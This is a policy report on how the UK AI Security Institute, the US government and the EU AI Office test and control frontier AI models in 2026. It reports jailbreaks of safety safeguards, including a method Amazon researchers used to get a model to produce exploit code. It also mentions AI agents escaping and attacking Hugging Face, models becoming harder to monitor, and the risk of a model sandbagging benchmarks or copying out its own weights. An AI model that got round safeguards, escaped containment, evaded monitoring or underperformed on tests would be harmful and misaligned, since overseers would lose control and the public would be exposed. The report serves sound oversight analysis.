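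The comparison between models is more convincing than the claim about hardened networks. If all three faced the same network, its flaws cannot explain why the two newer models always succeeded and the older one always failed.

The effect in government was quick. The institute had given Burnham the findings before he spoke to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, TRT Haber reports. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, and advised them to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC's Peter Haigh admitted that none of this advice was new, and said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

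An effect at OpenAI is harder to see. The company said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted wider access, but it did not attribute these measures to the institute's test. The model had been on sale for about two weeks when the public learned how it had performed on the test.

### A test of safeguards

An earlier British test led more clearly to fixes. In 2025 the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question.

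According to OpenAI's account from that year, it gave them far more access than a customer would get, including versions of the model without safeguards, prototypes of the safeguards and internal policy guidance. They could also have individual layers of protection switched off to examine the others. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the company responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and new training for the filters that catch dangerous requests.

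The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 suggests that safeguards were improving more widely. It compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. Narayan said that the institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used", according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

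However, two models are a small sample, and developers were also strengthening their safeguards on their own. The institute's testers eventually bypassed the safeguards of every system they tried. Needing seven hours is a serious obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but not for a skilled group with months to work.

### What Britain can offer in return

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain hosts no other developer of comparable size. Britain therefore has to give companies a reason to cooperate.

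The institute's skill is probably the best thing it can offer developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and several other national institutes, as well as evaluators in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. A developer that shares a model has it tested by experienced attackers at no charge and learns about flaws before criminals do.

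An assessment from outside the United States can also make a developer's claims more credible. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, sceptics could dismiss the claim as marketing, but security experts widely cited the UK institute's findings. The US institute could have provided similar confirmation, but it stopped publishing assessments of American models in 2026, which makes the British results more valuable to developers.

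Research funding is a weaker incentive for companies that can raise billions themselves. It could still pay for work that no single company has much reason to fund, such as finding ways to verify what developers are doing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to pursue one or two such subjects with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, but warn against turning the institute into a research funder.

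Britain also buys AI, and Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that it write the risk of losing access to frontier AI into procurement terms. They also recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of leaving the matter to companies. The second recommendation fits the events of September better, because neither skill nor purchasing power protected the institute's access then, and a change of policy in Washington restored it.

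If access to closed models failed again, the AI Security Institute could still test open-weight ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models would give Britain a fair idea of what closed ones could do half a year ago. The tests would help it defend against criminals, who can download the same models, but they would come too late to influence a closed model's release.

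### Working with other institutes

Britain has tried to make its access less dependent on individual companies by working with other governments. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and "model access", according to the AI Security Institute. They tested OpenAI's o1 together that year. The American request in September 2026 went against the spirit of that agreement, though perhaps not its terms.

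Ten governments and the EU agreed in May 2024 to link their institutes in an international network. Its members compare methods as well as results. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK institute led the tests for cybersecurity. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank them. Testing methods matter because two laboratories can give the same agent different scores if one allows it more attempts or more computing time.

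The UK's AI Security Institute says it has added separate partnerships, including an agreement with Australia in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This cooperation spreads expertise, but a partner without a frontier developer has no closed models to share. Only the United States could have made up for the access that Britain lost in September.

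### The argument over a British law

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would legislate to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It repeated the promise in January 2025 but had not introduced a bill when the American request became public. Ten days before Politico's report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

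Ministers have not ruled out legislation, but they have not committed to a law on access. In his October speech, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". He compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison supports his critics' case, because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission.

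Burnham took a similar position in late November. The institute had warned him in a letter that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and might not work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, and he hopes to conclude it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

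The case for waiting is reasonable, because the companies have given the institute valuable access without a law, and a British demand might provoke both them and Washington. But the government will make little progress toward its own goal of independent checks with a developer that refuses them.

### What a British law could reach

A British statute could claim authority over companies anywhere in the world, but officials would still need a way to enforce it. They could fine a developer's British subsidiary, restrict its sales in Britain or hold its managers there responsible, but they could not enter a data centre in California and copy the model.

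The threat would be strongest for a product that the company wanted to sell in Britain. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule requiring testing before release to British customers would not have applied to it. A broader law could cover every model made by a company that does business in Britain, including those it had no plans to sell there. Such a law would give the institute grounds to test Mythos 5.1, but it would also give the company more reason to leave the country.

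Even a company that wanted to stay in the British market would have to weigh it against its interests in the United States. If a developer earned 4% of its revenue in Britain, exclusion could cost it that 4%, but a serious dispute with the US government could threaten its government contracts, its offices and most of its customers.

A British law might still have helped in September, because the White House had made a request and, as far as anyone has reported, had not issued an order. Without one, a company that shared a model with Britain would have annoyed the White House to honor a voluntary arrangement. With one, the company could have replied that it had a legal duty to share the model, and the administration would have had to decide how hard to press its request. But the administration could have turned the request into an order under export law, as it had done with two of Anthropic's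 models in June, and a company with its staff and servers in the United States would almost certainly have obeyed that order over the British law.

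## The voluntary testing framework and the export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration took two opposite approaches to AI models that can break into computer networks. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test such models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department lifted the order after 18 days.

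### What the executive order offers developers

The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark to measure models' advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which might include companies that run power grids or banks.

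The 30 days look like a compromise. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The departments must consult NIST's director, but the order does not mention the US institute, which already had testing agreements with five developers.

In the order's first section, the administration accepts that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, but credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to its own refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Section 3, on testing, therefore states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

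That denial covers only section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves every power that other laws give a department, and one of those laws concerns exports.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron on 1 March 2027. It wants to offer Heron to selected companies on 31 March and to everyone in May.

| Step | What the government can do | Where the developer may decline |
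|---|---|---|
| 1. Asking about coverage | Discuss whether Heron might be a covered model | It need not ask |
| 2. The classified benchmark | Test Heron, after which the NSA's director decides | It need not supply Heron for testing |
| 3. Early access | Examine Heron from 1 to 31 March | It may refuse, or offer fewer days |
| 4. Findings | Share its assessment "as appropriate" | It need not fix anything |
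| 5. Trusted partners | Help to choose who gets Heron on 31 March | It may choose them alone |
| 6. General release | Nothing under this order | It needs no approval |

The developer has no say in the NSA director's decision, and the order provides no way to appeal it. But the decision by itself does not oblige the developer to do anything.

If NSA testers discover on 20 March that Heron can take over a hospital's network without human help, they can tell the developer, which would probably want to know, and ask it to delay the release. The developer can release Heron anyway without breaking any rule in the order.

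Refusing the review could still cost some companies money. TechTarget questions whether it will be voluntary in practice for developers that work for federal agencies or bid for government contracts.

### A framework kept from the public

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public has not seen it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that the executive order does not require it to. The companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they have essentially been relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*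 (2026).

What outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the main points:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them.
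- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment. Detailed logs record who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to change it.

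The framework excludes open models, which is odd because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to them, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. That would bring in American developers of open models but not Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can still download such models and test them after release, as the US institute did with GLM-5.2.

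Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads the limit on employees' access as a restriction on the developer's own staff. The limit could be important because companies often use a model internally for weeks before release, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. If Nolan's reading is right, a developer that agrees to the review also gives up some internal use of its model during the review.

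Smaller companies have particular reason to complain. Many were not at the briefing, and Semafor noted that they could face a complicated choice about joining a framework they had not seen. Nolan reports that developers of open models worry about losing customers to closed models that look "government-approved". For example, a hospital might prefer a model that the NSA has examined, while a small developer could not find out how to get its own model examined.

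Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, because if they were public, a developer could train its model to perform badly on them and so avoid being covered. But this does not explain why the White House should hide the review procedure or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked.

Critics who usually disagree with each other objected to the secrecy, which keeps them from checking their fears against the framework's text. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules and fears that the framework is too weak, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, fears that the framework is too strong and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

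### Who checks the NSA?

Before the framework was ready, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review under the order could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the testers had too little time. The exclusion of open models a month later was an example of such a narrow definition.

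The service also pointed out that the order provides no new money, and that a government store of sensitive model details and vulnerabilities would attract attackers. A developer that takes part may have to answer probing questions about its model's design and training data. A company can avoid both the security risk and the questions by not volunteering.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, is more concerned with the NSA's role. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

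Lincoln Laboratory and similar centres have secure buildings and suitable staff. They do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors, but might be slower to contradict the NSA in a politically awkward case.

### Participation and results by December

Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. CBS News reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

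By early December there appeared to be no public list of the models the government had reviewed under the framework, and no published results. The government has probably reviewed some models, since a senior official told Politico in September that the United States wanted to examine every new frontier model before its partners did. But outsiders cannot tell how many developers used the framework, whether any refused, or whether a review led to a fix.

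On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies that signed the September accord on self-regulation agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee should aim to have met. The accord had no deadlines at first, and none of the new ones concerns testing by the government.

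### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They phrased requests in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

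At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department had given the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

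The order did not forbid American citizens to use the models, but Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the finding was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and ordered the restriction only after it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities.

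Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including older ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the claim is specific enough to check, and the government has not published evidence against it.

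Théodore Christakis, a law professor, acknowledges in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern. If the government believed Sacks's version, it would have had reason to act quickly, since every hour of public access gave attackers more time. Whether the response was proportionate depends on the technical facts, which only one side has described in detail.

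### The legal basis, and two doubts about it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send these letters without first publishing a rule or taking comments, and has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

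The order's scope is open to doubt because its grounds concerned military intelligence services in a few named countries, but it applied to every foreign person in the world. It would have stopped a Danish student in Ohio from asking Fable for help with an essay. A worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

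The other doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto receives the model's answers, but the model stays on a server in the United States. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

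The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access to the model is almost as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why access to a chatbot should count as an export just because users could laboriously extract its abilities.

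Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations control "information necessary" to develop certain items, and a model's explanation of how to build a cyber weapon might be such information. This argument would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all answers, including those about the Danish student's essay, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

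The model weights fit export law best because they are technology that someone could carry abroad, but customers never receive them. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

A court might have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the next company to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty.

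### Secrecy and the missing criteria

Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous release. Anthropic's complaint in June was therefore about how the government used its power, and the company wanted a process set out in a statute and "grounded in technical facts".

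Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* raises similar objections. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, and its choice to single out Anthropic was unexplained. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected a political motive. The article adds that private orders to single companies may be the administration's only tool unless it considers wider safety rules.

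On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether officials had first sought a voluntary fix, whether other models had the same ability, and what criteria the department would use to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A developer would need all three answers to know how to avoid a similar order.

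### What ended it

Negotiation and a technical fix ended the order. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. By the company's figures, the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the US institute tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

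On 26 June Lutnick allowed named "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not explain what that meant. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

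Anthropic made four commitments when the order ended. It would give the government earlier and deeper access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, including access to their safeguards. It would quickly tell officials about significant ways of bypassing those safeguards. It would lend staff and computing power to joint research, and it would help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

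Lutnick explained publicly that his department had reassessed the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands. He did not say what score, repair or promise had been enough for him to lift the order, so other developers cannot tell whether blocking 95% of attempts would have satisfied him or whether the four commitments were necessary.

### What export law could and could not do

The order showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, without a new law or a court's permission. No voluntary agreement had ever done this. But the order had this effect partly because Anthropic didn't check its customers' passports when they signed up. If it had, it could have kept selling Fable to Americans, including those who would use it for crime. Export law restricts foreign access, so it doesn't address the danger of Americans using a model to break into hospitals.

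The law also gave officials no general right to inspect a model. Lutnick could forbid Anthropic to supply Fable to foreigners, but that power did not entitle him to the model's weights, its training records or an interview with Anthropic's engineers. Officials got deeper access because Anthropic wanted Fable back on the market. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to demand access to a model.

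An earlier order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is thought to be more than any model then on the market had used. Companies were to base the reported tests on NIST guidance once it existed, so a voluntary NIST text would have become part of a compulsory report. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

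| | 2023 reporting duty | Testing framework of 2026 | Export order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **See documents and results** | Yes, those named in the order | If the developer agrees | No general right |
| **Test the model** | No | If the developer agrees | No general right |
| **Stop distribution** | No | No | Yes, to foreign persons |
| **Punish disobedience** | Yes, for failing to report | No | Yes, for supplying without a licence |

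If the 2023 duty had still applied in June 2026, and Fable had been large enough to fall under it, officials would have had Anthropic's own test results. They could have compared them with Amazon's report and asked better questions on the first day, but they would still have needed another law to stop the model.

### Does the threat of an order make companies cooperate?

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, suggests that voluntary arrangements may need "tools with real coercive weight" behind them. A developer that knows the Commerce Department can shut off its product has good reason to cooperate with officials. CEPA also criticises how the government used such tools against Anthropic.

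Events soon after the order fit this view. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had requested this limit but had not ordered it. Anthropic's four commitments followed on 30 June, and the largest developers accepted the framework in August. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

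But the threat cannot explain all of this cooperation. All five companies with testing agreements signed them before anyone had used export law this way. Anthropic also says it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the executive order. The export order probably did more to make the companies willing to delay releases, which costs them money, than to make them willing to share models, which most were already doing.

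Other critics think the order will make companies more secretive about weaknesses. Fable's case gives them a strong argument, because Anthropic had done much of what a cooperative developer should. American and British government testers had examined the safeguards before launch, but the company still lost its product three days after release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" to use every time a vulnerability surfaces. All models have vulnerabilities, so a developer that reports one might fear the same treatment.

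The order may also discourage outsiders from reporting flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it presumably did not want Fable shut down. A researcher in a similar position might now tell only the developer, or nobody. Security experts complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Someone who wants to protect networks will hesitate to report a flaw if defenders lose their tools as a result.

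A simple example shows when a threat encourages silence. Suppose a developer discovers a way round its own safeguards, and a shutdown would cost it $100 million. The probabilities are illustrative:

- If it tells the government, there is a 10% chance of a shutdown, so reporting has an expected cost of $10 million.
- If it keeps quiet, there is a 25% chance that someone else reports the flaw, and then a 30% chance of a shutdown. The overall chance is 7.5%, so silence has an expected cost of $7.5 million.

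Staying silent about a flaw costs the developer less than reporting it. Doubling the cost of a shutdown would not change this, because reporting would then cost $20 million and silence $15 million. The government would do better to lower the cost of reporting or raise the cost of silence. If it promised developers who report a flaw two weeks to fix it before any order, the chance of a shutdown after reporting might fall to 2%, and reporting would cost only $2 million. Or it could always shut down a model whose developer had hidden a serious flaw, which would raise the cost of silence to $25 million.

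The lesson other companies took from June therefore depends partly on whose account they believe. If Sacks is right, officials asked for a repair first, and a developer can protect itself by making one promptly. If Anthropic is right, a minor finding led almost directly to a shutdown, and the safest course is to keep such findings from officials. The government could have settled the matter by answering the question from Congress about whether it had first sought a voluntary fix.

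The administration has continued to combine requests with warnings. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Developers are more likely to comply if they know what will happen to companies that report promptly and to those that do not.

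A common scale for weaknesses would help with this. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because eight other models could do the same. If the Commerce Department adopted such a scale and published the score at which it would act, a developer could report a minor flaw without risking its whole product. The department would also have to explain itself if it shut down a model over a flaw that scored below that threshold.

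## The EU AI Office, which can demand access and impose fines

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department could cut off Anthropic's models but had no general right to inspect them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can legally do both. Its AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, require changes and impose fines. By early December it had sent companies questions, but there was no public sign that it had used its other powers.

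### What the act requires of developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Every developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers have until August 2027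 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### From a question to a fine

| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary; an order to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
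| 101 | Impose a fine | The developer, deliberately or through negligence, broke the rules, withheld information or access, or ignored a required measure |

A request under Article 91 must state its purpose and deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes what inspectors can demand when evaluating a model, including its weights, its source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to change the system's state while they interact with it. They can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record their activity, so the developer cannot learn the test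 questions from them.

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its newest model cannot escape from the company's test environment, but offers only a two-page summary as proof. The AI Office can demand the full test records. If those are inconclusive, it can demand access to the model and try to make it escape. If it escapes, the Commission can require stronger containment or take the model off the EU market. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

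If the developer does nothing, the Commission can prepare a fine. It must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to answer. It has five years to impose the fine, counted from the day of the offence or, if the offence was continuous, from the day it ended.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the developer broke the act. This power resembles the American export order, but it would protect people in the EU from a dangerous model regardless of its users' nationality.

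The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

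### The code of practice

The act states its duties in general terms. To help companies meet them, the EU published a code of practice drafted by independent experts on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies choose whether to sign, and the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance. Unlike Ohio's safe harbour, the code does not protect anyone from lawsuits.

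Unlike the White House promises of 2023, the security duties require a signatory to set a security goal specifying which attackers it intends to protect the weights from. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which corresponds roughly to level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. The code does not automatically require protection against the state hacking agencies that worried American officials most.

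To meet its goal, a signatory should keep a register of the devices that hold its weights, limit who can access the weights, guard against insiders and have outsiders review its security. It can use other measures if they work equally well. The security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights, within five days of becoming aware of it.

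OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

A company that refuses to sign the code avoids its detailed commitments, but it has the same legal duties as one that signs and must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with the code and explain the differences. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information.

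### What a harmonised standard would add

The act treats the code as a temporary solution until there are harmonised standards, which give developers that follow them a presumption of conformity. If a standard described how to protect model weights, and a developer could show that it had followed the standard, the Commission would have to presume that the developer had met its duty to protect the weights, unless the Commission could prove otherwise.

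The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on securing model weights, for example, would not help a developer that had failed to report an incident. The code of practice gives no presumption, so the Commission can still find that a company that signed it broke the law.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appeared to be in place by December 2026.

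### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents developers, so he is well placed to know, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August.

The Commission sent safety requests to about ten companies with the most advanced models, seeking information on security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor their models after release. It also sent them guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about 20 companies received other requests about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Mondaq puts the number at more than 30, which may be the total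 for both groups.

After the attacks by AI agents in the summer, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office's legal power made a difference here, because the US institute could only have accepted the documents or asked again.

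The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a corrective order or a fine under these powers.

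The EU has not gained access faster than Britain so far, but the Commission could not demand access until August, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well its legal power works. The UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos in April. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the EU had gained access after three months.

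The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The UK institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no rules to enforce. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

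### State laws in the United States

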